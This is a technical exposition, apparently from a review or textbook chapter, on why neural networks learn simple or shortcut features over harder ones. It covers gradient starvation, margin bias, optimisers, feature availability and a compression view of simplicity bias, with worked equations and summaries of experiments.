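Each effective weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size. This rate is 2*g* times the weight for the strong feature and *g* times the weight for the weak one. Because *g* is the same for both, the logarithm of *u*₁ always rises twice as much as the logarithm of *u*₂.

For the strong feature to contribute 5, *u*₁ must grow from 0.01 to 5, a factor of 500. Over the same period, *u*₂ grows by a factor of √500, about 22.4, and reaches 0.224. The weak feature's contribution is half of that, about 0.11, so the ratio of the strong contribution to the weak one is now about 45 to 1.

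The weak feature loses its training signal before it has grown much. At the start *g* is about 0.5, so the weak feature's effective weight grows by about 50% per unit of time. By the time the strong feature contributes 5, *g* has fallen to 0.006 and the growth rate to 0.6%. In a one-layer network, the weak feature gains most while the error is large, because its growth does not depend on its current weight. In a two-layer network it gains little during that period, because its growth does depend on its current weight, which starts tiny. If the weak feature had been trained alone for the same length of time, its contribution would have reached about 3.7.

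| Network | Starting effective weight | Weak feature's contribution when the strong one contributes 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0 | 1.25 | 4 to 1 |
| Two layers | 1 | 1.12 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Two layers | 0.01 | 0.11 | 45 to 1 |
| Two layers | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 447 to 1 |
| Three layers | 0.01 | 0.028 | 178 to 1 |

Near-exclusion requires small starting weights and a clear difference in feature strength, as well as depth. A two-layer network that starts with large weights uses both features almost as a one-layer network does, because its weights need little compounding growth. Two features of equal strength contribute equally at any depth. If the weak feature has a strength of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ratio of the two features' contributions in a two-layer network with starting weights of 0.01 is only about 2 to 1.

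*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) derives the same growth equation for a less artificial network, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Its solution gives the S-shaped learning curve that practitioners often see, with slow progress, then a rapid rise, then a plateau. The derivation requires that all examples of a class be identical and that the two classes start out activating different units. The separate paths in the example are also a simplification, because features share units in a real network.

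### Gradient starvation

The same 2018 paper introduced the name "gradient starvation" for cases in which the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. Frequency has much the same effect as strength, since a feature that appears in more examples receives more updates. Tachet des Combes and colleagues calculated that if one class makes up 80% of the data and the inputs are the same size, the network reaches a given confidence on that class about four times as fast as on the other. They also thought starvation might help explain why networks generalise well, because it leads them to the simplest explanation first.

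Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the idea formally and proved a theorem about it. They began with two-dimensional points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. The narrow gap was enough to bring the loss close to zero. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

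Their theory applies in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the scores are a linear function of the weights. Let Φ be a table with one row per training example and one column per weight, containing the slope of each example's score with respect to each weight. Multiplying each row by the example's label gives *Y*Φ, and a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits this into

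*Y*Φ = *USV*ᵀ

Each row of *V*ᵀ is a direction in the space of weights, and these directions are what Pezeshki and colleagues call features. The diagonal entries of *S*, the singular values, are the features' strengths *s*ⱼ. Column *j* of *U* lists how much of feature *j* each example contains, with a positive entry wherever the feature agrees with the label. The network's *response* to its features is

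*z* = *U*ᵀ*Yŷ*

where *ŷ* is the list of scores. The response *z*ⱼ therefore adds up the scores in the correct direction, weighted by the amount of feature *j* in each example.

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a weight-decay penalty of (*λ*/2)‖*θ*‖², where *θ* is the list of all weights and *λ* now stands for the strength of the penalty. With *z*\* as the response at the minimum, feature *i* starves feature *j* if

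d*z*ⱼ\*/d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

In words, making feature *i* stronger would leave the trained network with a smaller response to feature *j*. (The printed definition has *z*ᵢ\*, but the theorem that follows makes clear that *z*ⱼ\* is intended.)

The formula for the response at the minimum, *z*\* = (1/*λ*)*S*²*U*ᵀ*α*\*, shows why. The vector *α*\* lists the remaining error on each example, which is the probability that the trained network gives to the wrong label. The response to a weak feature depends on the feature's strength and on the remaining errors in the examples containing it. A strong feature that reduces those errors also reduces the response to the weak one.

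In the one-layer example with a weight-decay penalty of 0.01, the same weak feature contributes less to the score at the minimum when the data also contain a strong feature. It contributes 2.29 with no strong feature, 0.71 with a strong feature of strength 1, and 0.27 with one of strength 2.

Theorem 2 of *Gradient Starvation* proves the inequality for two features, d*z*₂\*/d(*s*₁²) < 0, when *s*₁² > *s*₂². The proof assumes that the network is in the neural tangent kernel regime, that the task has two labels, and that the weight decay is above zero but small compared with the squared strengths. It also assumes that the matrix *U* has the rows (√(1 − *δ*²), −*δ*) and (*δ*, √(1 − *δ*²)) for a small positive *δ*, so each feature appears mainly in its own example or group of examples and slightly in the other's. If *δ* were zero, the examples containing one feature would contain none of the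 other, and learning one could not change the errors on the other's examples.

This is quite different from the case of two features that are both present in every image. In the worked example, the weak feature is always exactly half of the strong one, so the decomposition would merge them into a single direction, leaving no separate weak feature for the strong one to starve. The definition can separate colour from shape only if they vary at least partly independently across the examples, for instance because some reds are deeper than others. Even then, the directions it finds may not match what a person would call colour or shape.

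Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) remark in an appendix to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show the gradients shrinking from one training step to the next. This is true of the theorem, which compares the end points of training on datasets with different feature strengths. A linearised network with weight decay has the same end point whatever route training takes. Pezeshki and colleagues did plot how the responses change during training for the crescents, and the second response was lower when a straight line could separate the points. The worked examples show the gradients themselves shrinking, but only in networks with a few weights. The general claim that a network learns one feature and then loses the signal for another has more support from such examples and from experiments than from the gradient starvation theorem.

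### A complex feature may get no signal to begin with

A network can also favor one feature over the other before its error has shrunk at all, as in the theorem of Shah and colleagues. In its dataset, the first of *d* inputs is a linear feature that is always +1 for one label and −1 for the other. The second is a three-slab feature whose slabs are the single values −1, 0 and 1. The remaining *d* − 2 inputs are random noise.

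The network has one hidden layer of *k* ReLU units and computes

*f*(*x*) = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ ReLU(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ)

The output weights *v*ⱼ are randomly fixed at +1/√*k* or −1/√*k*. Training changes only the first layer, which starts with very small random weights. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)), has a constant slope until *y f*(*x*) reaches 1 and zero slope after that. The number of training examples must be at least proportional to *d*², and *d* must be large compared with √*k* log *k*.

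After a number of steps that does not grow with *d*, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, and with high probability the weights of every hidden unit *j* satisfy

- linear feature: |*w*₁ⱼ| = (2/√*k*)(1 − *c*/√(log *d*)) + *O*(1/(√(*dk*) log *d*))
- three-slab feature: |*w*₂ⱼ| = *O*(1/(√(*dk*) log *d*))
- all noise inputs together: ‖*w*₃:*d*,ⱼ‖ = *O*(1/(√*k* log *d*))

where *c* is a constant and *O*(·) means "at most a constant times". The weight on the linear feature is larger than the weight on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √*d*, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values. Shah and colleagues add that this holds even when the gap between the labels is much narrower along the linear feature than along the slab feature.

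Şirin and colleagues explain the proof using the product of each example's label and feature value, which determines which way the example pushes a weight. For the linear feature this product is always 1, so the pushes add up. For the slab feature it can be 1, −1 or 0, so the pushes largely cancel. The network could start to use the slabs only if its hidden units already responded differently to the two outer bands, and they barely do when the starting weights are tiny.

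The hinge loss then keeps the network from learning the slabs. About half the units have a positive output weight, so weights of 2/√*k* on the linear feature add up to a score of just under 1, almost exactly where the loss and its gradient drop to zero. Starvation here adds to the large head start that the linear feature already had. The theorem goes no further, and its choice of loss matters because cross-entropy would have left a faint signal, although the experiments of Shah and colleagues suggest that networks trained with cross-entropy also ignore the slabs.

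### Why longer training may not help

In the two-layer example, starvation keeps the weak feature from ever catching up, however long training continues. When the strong feature's contribution has risen from 5 to 20, the weak feature's has only doubled, to 0.22, so the ratio between them has grown from 45:1 to 89:1. The loss at that point is about two billionths.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found a similar concentration in larger networks that start with very small weights. At first all scores are close to zero, so every example has the same error of 0.5 and the hidden units hardly affect one another. How fast a unit grows then depends on the direction *v* of its incoming weights, through the function

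*G*(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 0.5 *y*ᵢ*φ*(*v*, *x*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of examples and *φ* is the unit's output. Units that line up with the largest positive or negative values of *G* grow fastest, and the smaller the starting weights, the more completely they dominate. They then reach ordinary size without turning much, so that a network with thousands of units behaves like one with a few. This part of the proof applies to almost any dataset.

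Tsoy and Konstantinov's analysis of the last stage of training requires a dataset whose points lie in four clusters, with one label at the left and right and the other at the top and bottom, so no straight line can separate the labels. As training continues indefinitely, the share of the network's weight in the four cluster directions approaches 100%. The proof relies on an assumption about how a network of only four units converges, which they supported with simulations and partial results but did not prove. The dataset also has no simple sufficient feature, so the result shows how a network concentrates on what it learned early but does not directly show it neglecting a sufficient feature.

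They tested that connection on a ten-category version of the digit-and-photograph images, in which the digit always matched the category of the photograph. They trained a ResNet-18 for 256 epochs (passes through the data), with starting weights 1/32 of their usual size. At intervals they trained a probe on its last-layer activations to identify the photograph's category when the digit no longer matched it. The probe's accuracy never exceeded about 45%. Chance is 10%, so the network retained some information about the photographs, but the same network trained on photographs alone reached about 90%.

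Between epochs 64 and 256, the probe's accuracy fell by about 8% when it was trained with a small penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the accuracy held steady, but the probe needed much larger weights. The information about the photograph seems to have become weaker relative to the rest of the activations without disappearing. Someone reusing a network for a new task may therefore do better with a version from the middle of training than with the final one.

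### The preference for a large margin

Cross-entropy also pushes the network towards a large margin. Examples with low scores keep the largest errors, so training continues to raise the lowest scores. In a linear network, the classifier with the largest margin has the smallest sum of squared weights of all those that give every example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction.

In the one-layer example, the weights that give a score of 1 with the smallest sum of squares are 0.8 and 0.4. Their contributions are 0.8 and 0.2, again a ratio of 4 to 1. In the two-layer network, the smallest sum comes from using the strong path alone. Two equal weights that produce an effective weight of *u* have squares that sum to 2|*u*|, so the strong path can give a score of 1 with a sum of 2, while the weak path would need an effective weight of 2 and a sum of 4. Any mixture of the two paths has a sum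 above 2. A network can therefore have the largest margin relative to the size of its weights and still ignore a feature completely.

This partly resolves the apparent contradiction between neglected features and the theory of large margins. Pezeshki and colleagues make the related point that a network can have the largest possible margin in its hidden layer while its boundary lies very close to the data in the input space. Only the distance in the input space matters to an attacker who alters the input.

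Large margins can even favour a feature that sometimes mispredicts the label. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear network on 1,000 examples. One input was a stable feature equal to the label *y*, another was a shortcut equal to 10*z*, where *z* matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the other 298 were noise. The network classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which *z* matched the label only 10% of the time.

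Starvation alone cannot explain this result, because the shortcut misclassifies about 100 training examples and leaves them with a large error. The network could reduce that error by learning the stable feature, but it can also do so by memorising the noise in those examples. In a linear network, a gradient step on one example raises that example's score in proportion to the sum of its squared inputs. The shortcut contributes 100 to that sum, the noise about 298 and the stable feature 1.

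Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the shortcut has a large enough scale and fails on few enough examples, and there are enough noise inputs. A rough calculation based loosely on their proof shows why. Using the stable feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. In this example, the shortcut has a scale of 10 and fails on 10 of 1,000 examples, and there are 1,000 noise inputs. A shortcut weight of 0.3 contributes 3 to the score but adds only 0.09 to the sum of squared weights. The 10 failures start at −3, and noise weights that raise them by about 5 add another 0.25. The noise weights change the other examples' scores by only about 0.5 in either direction, so nearly all stay well above 1. The sum of squared weights is then 0.34, about a third of what it is with the stable feature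 alone.

The network in their experiment had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so shortcut learning does not require more weights than examples, a condition other researchers have blamed for it. They also proved that a linear network with fewer weights than examples can use only the stable feature if it has to give every training example exactly the same score in the correct direction. This supports their view that the preference for large margins causes the problem, and it led them to design loss functions, which they call margin control, that discourage scores from rising without limit.

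The argument applies better to a shortcut that is sometimes wrong than to two sufficient features. When both features are always right, either one alone can give every example the same score, so equal scores give no reason to prefer one feature over the other.

### SGD and Adam

The examples so far use plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a small gradient changes by small steps. Adam, the most common optimiser for large models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of its gradient.

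Sign descent should help a weak feature. In the two-layer example, both paths grow at the same speed because only the signs of their gradients affect the updates. Their effective weights stay equal, so when the strong feature contributes 5, the weak one contributes 2.5 instead of 0.11.

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that the optimizer can determine whether a two-layer network uses one input or both. In their data, the points with one label formed a single cluster and the points with the other label formed two. The first input almost separated the labels, and the second added some information. With gradient descent, every hidden unit lined up with the first input, and the decision boundary was straight. With sign descent, some units pointed diagonally, and the boundary bent, which brought it closer to the best possible one. In a related experiment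 with Adam and cross-entropy loss, the gain in accuracy was only 0.32%.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a linear loss, whose slope is the same for every example throughout training. The error signal from each example therefore never shrinks, so gradient descent neglected the second input without gradient starvation in the strict sense. The first input had the more consistent gradient throughout, as in the theorem on slabs.

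In experiments with cross-entropy, Adam reduced the neglect of one feature but did not remove it. One task was to tell the digit 0, which always had a small red patch in the corner, from the digits 1 and 2, which had a green one. When the researchers swapped the patches at test time, a two-layer network was right 66.6% of the time if trained with SGD and 86% if trained with Adam. They then trained larger networks on images of a digit above a photograph of a vehicle. The photograph always matched the label, and the digit matched it in 95% of the images. The table gives accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle.

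| Worst-group accuracy | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced with black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

An accuracy of 14% is far better than 1%, but random guessing would give 50%, so the network trained with Adam still followed the digit most of the time in that group. The last row suggests that both networks represented the vehicles much better than they used them.

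These results seem to conflict with those of Pezeshki and colleagues, who found that Adam did not restore the curved boundary between the crescents. They also seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, who saw the same extreme neglect under every optimiser they tried. The data may explain part of the difference. In the photograph task, 5% of the images contradicted the digit, so a network that relied on the digit still made errors that it could correct by learning the vehicle. This cannot explain the result with the coloured patches, which always indicated the correct label.

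Another possible explanation is that Adam adjusts each weight separately, so its effect depends on how the features line up with the inputs. In the one-layer example under sign descent, the weak feature contributes half as much as the strong one when each feature has its own input. If the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, one carries the sum of the two features and the other carries their difference. The two weights still grow at equal speed, but the weak feature's two contributions to the score cancel exactly, so the network uses only the strong feature. Shah and colleagues rotated their synthetic data at random, which may have removed any advantage Adam would have had. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

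Photographs mix their features across pixels too. Şirin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to recognise types of ground, such as leaves or grass, and found that it relied on gradual changes in brightness and colour across an image at the expense of fine texture. The simple feature did about the same harm under both optimizers they tested: removing only the most gradual component from all the images raised accuracy, averaged over six settings of each optimizer, from 69.0% to 76.0% with SGD and from 69.7% to 76.1% with Adam.

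Some of the preference may not come from gradients. Şirin and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chiang and colleagues, who found that optimisers that don't use gradients also favour simple solutions. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the weights that give the simple solution filled a region about a million times larger than those that give the complex one. Even a method that picked weights at random until some fitted the data would therefore nearly always end up with the simple feature.

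## How predictivity, ease of extraction and the amount of data decide the choice

In the worked examples of gradient starvation, the strong feature was the one with larger values. Features in real data differ in many other ways, and a feature that is easier to extract often differs in predictivity too, so it is hard to tell why a network preferred it. Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could set predictivity and availability (ease of extraction) separately. They note that the "strength" of a feature in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory combines the two.

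### A dataset with two adjustable features

Each example starts with a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature *z*₁ and a core feature *z*₂. Each number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on *yμ*₁ for the shortcut and *yμ*₂ for the core. The further the centre is from zero, the more often the sign of the number matches the label. A centre 1.282 from zero gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a centre 1.036 from zero gives 0.85. The random parts of the two numbers are also correlated, with a coefficient of 0.6 in the main experiments.

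The network sees only a list *x* of 100 numbers that contains both features:

*x* = *a*₁*z*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂*w*₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are random directions of length 1. The factors *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the *amplifications* of the two features. Amplification is the first of two controls on availability, and it represents a feature's redundancy as well as its size, because copying a feature into four inputs has much the same effect as doubling its value.

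The second control is *nesting*. Before adding a feature to the input, the researchers can pass it through a random network with several layers of tanh units, which squash values into a fixed range. The input still contains the feature, but the network being trained has to undo more layers to recover it.

To measure reliance, the researchers test a trained network on 900 points that cover all combinations of low and high values of the two features. With the network's answer *ŷ* coded as 0 or 1 and *n* as the number of points,

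reliance = (2/*n*) (|Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*₁)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*₂)|)

This is +1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The *shortcut bias* compares the network with the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard statistical method, is the optimal classifier when both classes form bell-shaped clusters of the same spread, as they do here. The subtraction is needed because even the optimal classifier uses the shortcut a little. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90 and a correlation of 0.6, LDA gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. A network that weighted the two features equally would therefore have a reliance of zero but a positive shortcut bias.

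### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.90 and trained networks with eight layers of 128 ReLU units on 3,200 examples. When the shortcut was equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever feature had the greater amplification. With enough amplification of the shortcut, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. One network the researchers show in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The pattern held when they changed the correlation to 0.4 or 0.8.

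Deeper networks had a larger bias in an experiment where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature. This fits the earlier two-layer and three-layer examples, in which each extra layer made the competition between the features more uneven.

Nonlinear activation functions also increased the bias. With equally predictive features and an amplification ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units relied on the shortcut more than linear networks of the same shape. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, whereas linear networks showed little bias.

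The linear result differs from the earlier one-layer example, where the strong feature contributed four times as much as the weak one, because the data are different. In that example the weak feature was always exactly half of the strong one, so many weightings fitted the labels equally well and the training procedure determined which one the network learned. In this dataset each feature has its own noise, so only one weighting minimizes the squared error, which was the loss in these experiments. A linear network can reach that weighting whatever the amplification, because a weight 64 times smaller offsets a feature 64 times larger. When the two labels are equally common, LDA finds the same weighting. A linear network that trains for long enough should therefore have no shortcut bias by this measure.

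As expected, when both features had the same amplification, networks preferred the one that was not nested. Hermann and Lampinen had already found that networks prefer an easy feature to one that requires XOR.

The researchers then tested amplification in images. Each image contained a circle and a square that did not overlap, and the colour of each shape encoded one feature. The circle encoded the shortcut, and its area ranged from one to five times a base of 400 pixels. When the two features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. At four times the base area, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was the poorer predictor. Increasing the number of pixels a feature covers therefore has an effect like amplification. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks so often classify photographs by the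 background, which usually takes up more of the image than the object.

### Birds, backgrounds and smiles

They tested that idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds whose photographs are pasted onto water and land backgrounds. The type of bird matched the label in 99% of the training images, and they varied how often the background matched it. They then tested a ResNet-18 on images where the bird and background agreed and on images where they conflicted.

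As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on the matching images and fell on the conflicting ones. Both changes were much larger than they would have been for an optimal classifier. The results were similar on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. There the network had to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive", and the competing feature was whether the person was smiling. Since predictivity could not explain the networks' behaviour, the researchers concluded that backgrounds and smiles were more available.

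This reasoning is incomplete because the optimal classifier in the comparison is given the correct bird type and background, whereas the ResNet-18 had to learn to recognise birds from 1,200 images. A network that can tell the birds apart only 80% of the time will be more accurate if it relies on a background that is right 90% of the time. The difference between the network and the optimal classifier therefore reflects both a bias towards backgrounds and a limited ability to recognise birds.

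Changing the images gives better evidence. The researchers made the bird larger, removed patches of the background, turned it grey, filtered out its fine detail or covered it with noise. None of these changes altered how often bird and background matched the label, yet each made the networks follow the bird more often when the two conflicted. The changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, in which the researchers trained only the last layer, although pretraining made the network more accurate on conflicting images.

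### What the kernel theory proves

Hermann and colleagues also used the neural tangent kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*′), to ask why linear and ReLU networks differ. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of scores that the kernel only rescales. If *p* is the distribution of the inputs, an eigenfunction *φ* satisfies

*λφ*(*x*) = ∫ *k*(*x*, *x*′) *φ*(*x*′) *p*(*x*′) d*x*′

and a very wide network learns patterns with a large eigenvalue *λ* faster.

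Call the centre of the examples labelled +1 *m* = (*a*₁*μ*₁, *a*₂*μ*₂), so that the other centre is −*m*. Under the assumptions of the proof, a linear network has just one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, and it is proportional to the dot product *m* · *x*. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has a second eigenfunction,

*φ*(*x*) = (‖*x*‖ / 2‖*m*‖)(1 + cos² *θ*)

where *θ* is the angle between *x* and *m*. Its value is the same at both centres, so it can't separate the labels by itself, but it responds differently from *m* · *x* when the scale of one feature changes.

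The theorems compare the network's prediction function before and after a small change in the amplification of one feature, using a normalised dot product that is 1 if the two functions differ only in overall size. The sensitivity *ζ* to a feature is a derivative of this product with respect to the feature's amplification. If the first derivative is the same for both features, the researchers compare the second derivatives, then the third, and so on until they find a difference.

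The analysis never finds a bias in linear networks, but this does not show that they use the two features equally. With a single eigenfunction, a change in amplification can only multiply the whole prediction function by a constant, which the normalisation removes, so the sensitivity is zero for both features. In fact, *m* · *x* gives each hidden number *z* a weight proportional to *a*²*μ*, which favours the amplified feature, as in the one-layer example. A better explanation for the low bias of linear networks in the experiments is that they can undo the amplification during training.

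For ReLU networks, the difference first appears in the ninth derivative:

|*ζ*₁| − |*ζ*₂| = (5670 / ‖*m*‖¹⁸) (*a*₁*a*₂*μ*₁*μ*₂)⁸ (*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²)

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean, *aμ*. If the features are equally predictive, the more available one always has the larger product.

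When predictivities differ, the rule gives the exact ratio of availabilities at which the shortcut starts to dominate. For a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and a core feature with 0.90, the means are 1.036 and 1.282. The shortcut dominates when *a*₁ × 1.036 is greater than *a*₂ × 1.282, which means it must be more than about 1.24 times as available as the core feature.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The eighth derivative is the same for both features, so they differ only in a small correction to a tiny effect. With two equal features, changing the scale of one by 10% would alter the comparison by less than one part in a trillion. That is too small to account for a shortcut bias of 0.53 by itself.

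The proof also depends on approximations. It treats the network as infinitely wide, with a kernel that stays fixed during training, and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic one. It also assumes that the examples with each label lie very close to their centre, which lets the researchers evaluate each integral only at the two centres. That assumption fits poorly with the exchange rate of 1.24. A predictivity of 0.85 or 0.90 requires broad, overlapping clusters, because tight ones would make both features almost perfect predictors. The rate is therefore a rough guide to how availability and predictivity trade off.

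### Spread, frequency and the optimiser

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of tight clusters "somewhat risky", since real data are more scattered. They studied linear networks on data where most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut matches the label and a few belong to clusters in which it does not. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, a network trained with squared error gives the direction of each cluster a weight of

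*w* = *π*‖*μ*‖ / (*σ*² + *π*‖*μ*‖²)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the examples, *μ* is its centre and *σ*² is the variance, here the same for every cluster.

Suppose two clusters each hold 45% of the examples, two others each hold 5%, and every centre has length 1. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 for the large clusters and 0.83 for the small ones. With a variance of 0.25, they are 0.64 and 0.17, so the large clusters get nearly four times the weight. A linear network can therefore depend heavily on a common shortcut when the data are realistically spread out.

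This doesn't contradict the low shortcut bias that Hermann and colleagues measured in linear networks. Lim and colleagues' network is the best linear fit to its training data, so its use of the shortcut would be optimal under a formula that subtracts LDA's reliance on the shortcut. It does weaken the case that large margins cause shortcut learning, because Lim and colleagues proved that a strong penalty on the size of the scores, similar to Puli and colleagues' margin control, brings the network to the same uneven solution.

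They also proposed a way to estimate availability in real photographs. If *K* is the table of kernel values for every pair of images and *g* is the list of labels that a feature would assign, the availability of the feature is

*g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖²‖*K*‖)

This measure is high when images that share a label under the feature also have similar effects on one another during training. In a pretrained ResNet-18, it was higher for the shortcut than for the correct labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA. In images of digits with a patch in the corner, it rose as the patch grew from 1 to 49 pixels. The Waterbirds and CelebA results are less independent than they appear, because the researchers identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

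*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar trade-off between predictivity and strength for a linear model whose core feature is always right. If the shortcut matches the label in a fraction *q* of the examples, the model favours it when its strength times (2*q* − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. At *q* = 0.9, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong. Above the same threshold, gradient descent starting from zero increases the shortcut's weight faster than the core feature's. In simulations, the loss on the examples that the shortcut got wrong changed at about this threshold.

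The level of availability at which a misleading feature does harm can depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more equal rates, on images of digits that contained a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it concentrated on the digit. As the pixel got brighter, it became the dominant feature, and Muon overtook SGD.

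### Many equally predictive cues

Researchers cannot set the amplification of colour and shape on a common scale. Scimeca and colleagues instead made several cues equally predictive and recorded which one the network used. Their images showed a simple shape on a black background, and the object's colour, size, shape and orientation each indicated the correct one of three labels. They trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them with one another.

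All three networks classified by colour with nearly 100% accuracy. For the fully connected network and the transformer, accuracy by any other cue was 33%, which is chance. The ResNet-20 also relied slightly on size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers made colour uninformative, size became the main cue. The order of the cues hardly varied over ten runs with different starting weights.

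Networks trained on photographs of faces showed a similar but weaker pattern. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the reliance on ethnicity to skin colour and warn that a network may rely on a sensitive attribute merely because it is easy to learn. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' predictions, so the photographs probably contained another useful, unlabelled feature.

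To find out why colour wins, the researchers estimated how much of the space of possible weights each solution occupies. They first trained a network to classify by one cue, on images where only that cue predicted the label. They then moved its weights a certain distance in a random direction and trained it again on images where all the cues matched. The distance at which the network stopped favouring its original cue measures the size of the solution's *basin of attraction*, the region of starting weights from which training leads back to it.

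Colour-based networks returned to colour even after large changes, whereas networks based on the other cues drifted towards colour as the changes grew. The researchers also traced paths through weight space between solutions, along which the networks still classified the training images correctly. On the path from a colour-based network to an orientation-based one, the networks relied on colour for almost the whole path.

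The proposed explanation is the complexity of each cue, which is in principle the length of the shortest program that computes its labels (its Kolmogorov complexity). Nobody can calculate this exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues instead counted the weights in the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn the labels with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Weights needed | Order of preference (ResNet-20) | Order of basin size |
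|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The order of complexity matches the order of preference, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The order of basin size also matches, except for size and shape. To connect complexity with the choice of cue, the researchers use an earlier result about networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability that such a network computes a function *f* with complexity *K*(*f*) is at most about 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*), where the constants *a* and *b* do not depend on *f*. Complex functions must therefore be rare among random networks, but the formula doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common.

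This is suggestive evidence that colour-based solutions occupy more of the parameter space. But measuring the basins involves retraining the network after each change, so a wide basin may result partly from the optimiser's bias towards colour. Complexity here is also specific to a ResNet, and an architecture suited to other patterns could need fewer weights for a different cue. In Hermann and Lampinen's earlier work, decodability before training predicted the preferred feature and took less computation to measure, though they tested fewer pairs of features.

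### Learning as data compression

The experiments so far used a fixed amount of data for each comparison. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose that whether a network uses a simple or a complex feature depends on the number of training examples. They start from the *minimum description length* principle, which treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible.

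Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting the labels and then transmit whatever is needed to correct the rule's mistakes. The expected total for *N* examples is

total = cost of the rule + *N* × average error cost per example

The loss on an example is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the rule gave to the correct label. A rule that is right half the time has a loss of 1 bit per example, and one that is always right and certain has a loss of zero.

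Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 89% of the time. If its confidence matches its accuracy, correcting its errors takes 0.5 bits per example. A complex rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and is always right.

| Training examples | Simple rule, 89% right | Complex rule, always right | Simple rule, if always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 bits | 1,100 bits | 100 bits |
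| 2,000 | 1,100 bits | 1,100 bits | 100 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,100 bits | 1,100 bits | 100 bits |

The complex rule becomes the better choice after 2,000 examples, when encoding the simple rule's errors takes as many bits as the complex rule's extra 1,000. If the simple rule is right 95% of the time instead, the switch happens after about 3,500 examples. If the simple rule is also perfect, the switch never happens, because the complex rule needs 1,000 more bits and there are no errors for it to avoid.

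To apply this to networks, Marty and colleagues need the description length of the rule a network has learned. They estimate it by *prequential coding*, in which the sender transmits the labels one at a time and both sides retrain the same network on all the labels sent so far. An untrained network can only guess, so early labels take more bits, and the number of bits per label falls as the network learns until it settles at a final level. The rule's description length is the total number of bits used above that level. If each of the first 100 labels takes 1 bit more than the final level and later labels take no extra bits, the description length is 100 bits. In practice, the researchers retrained the network at only a limited number of dataset sizes.

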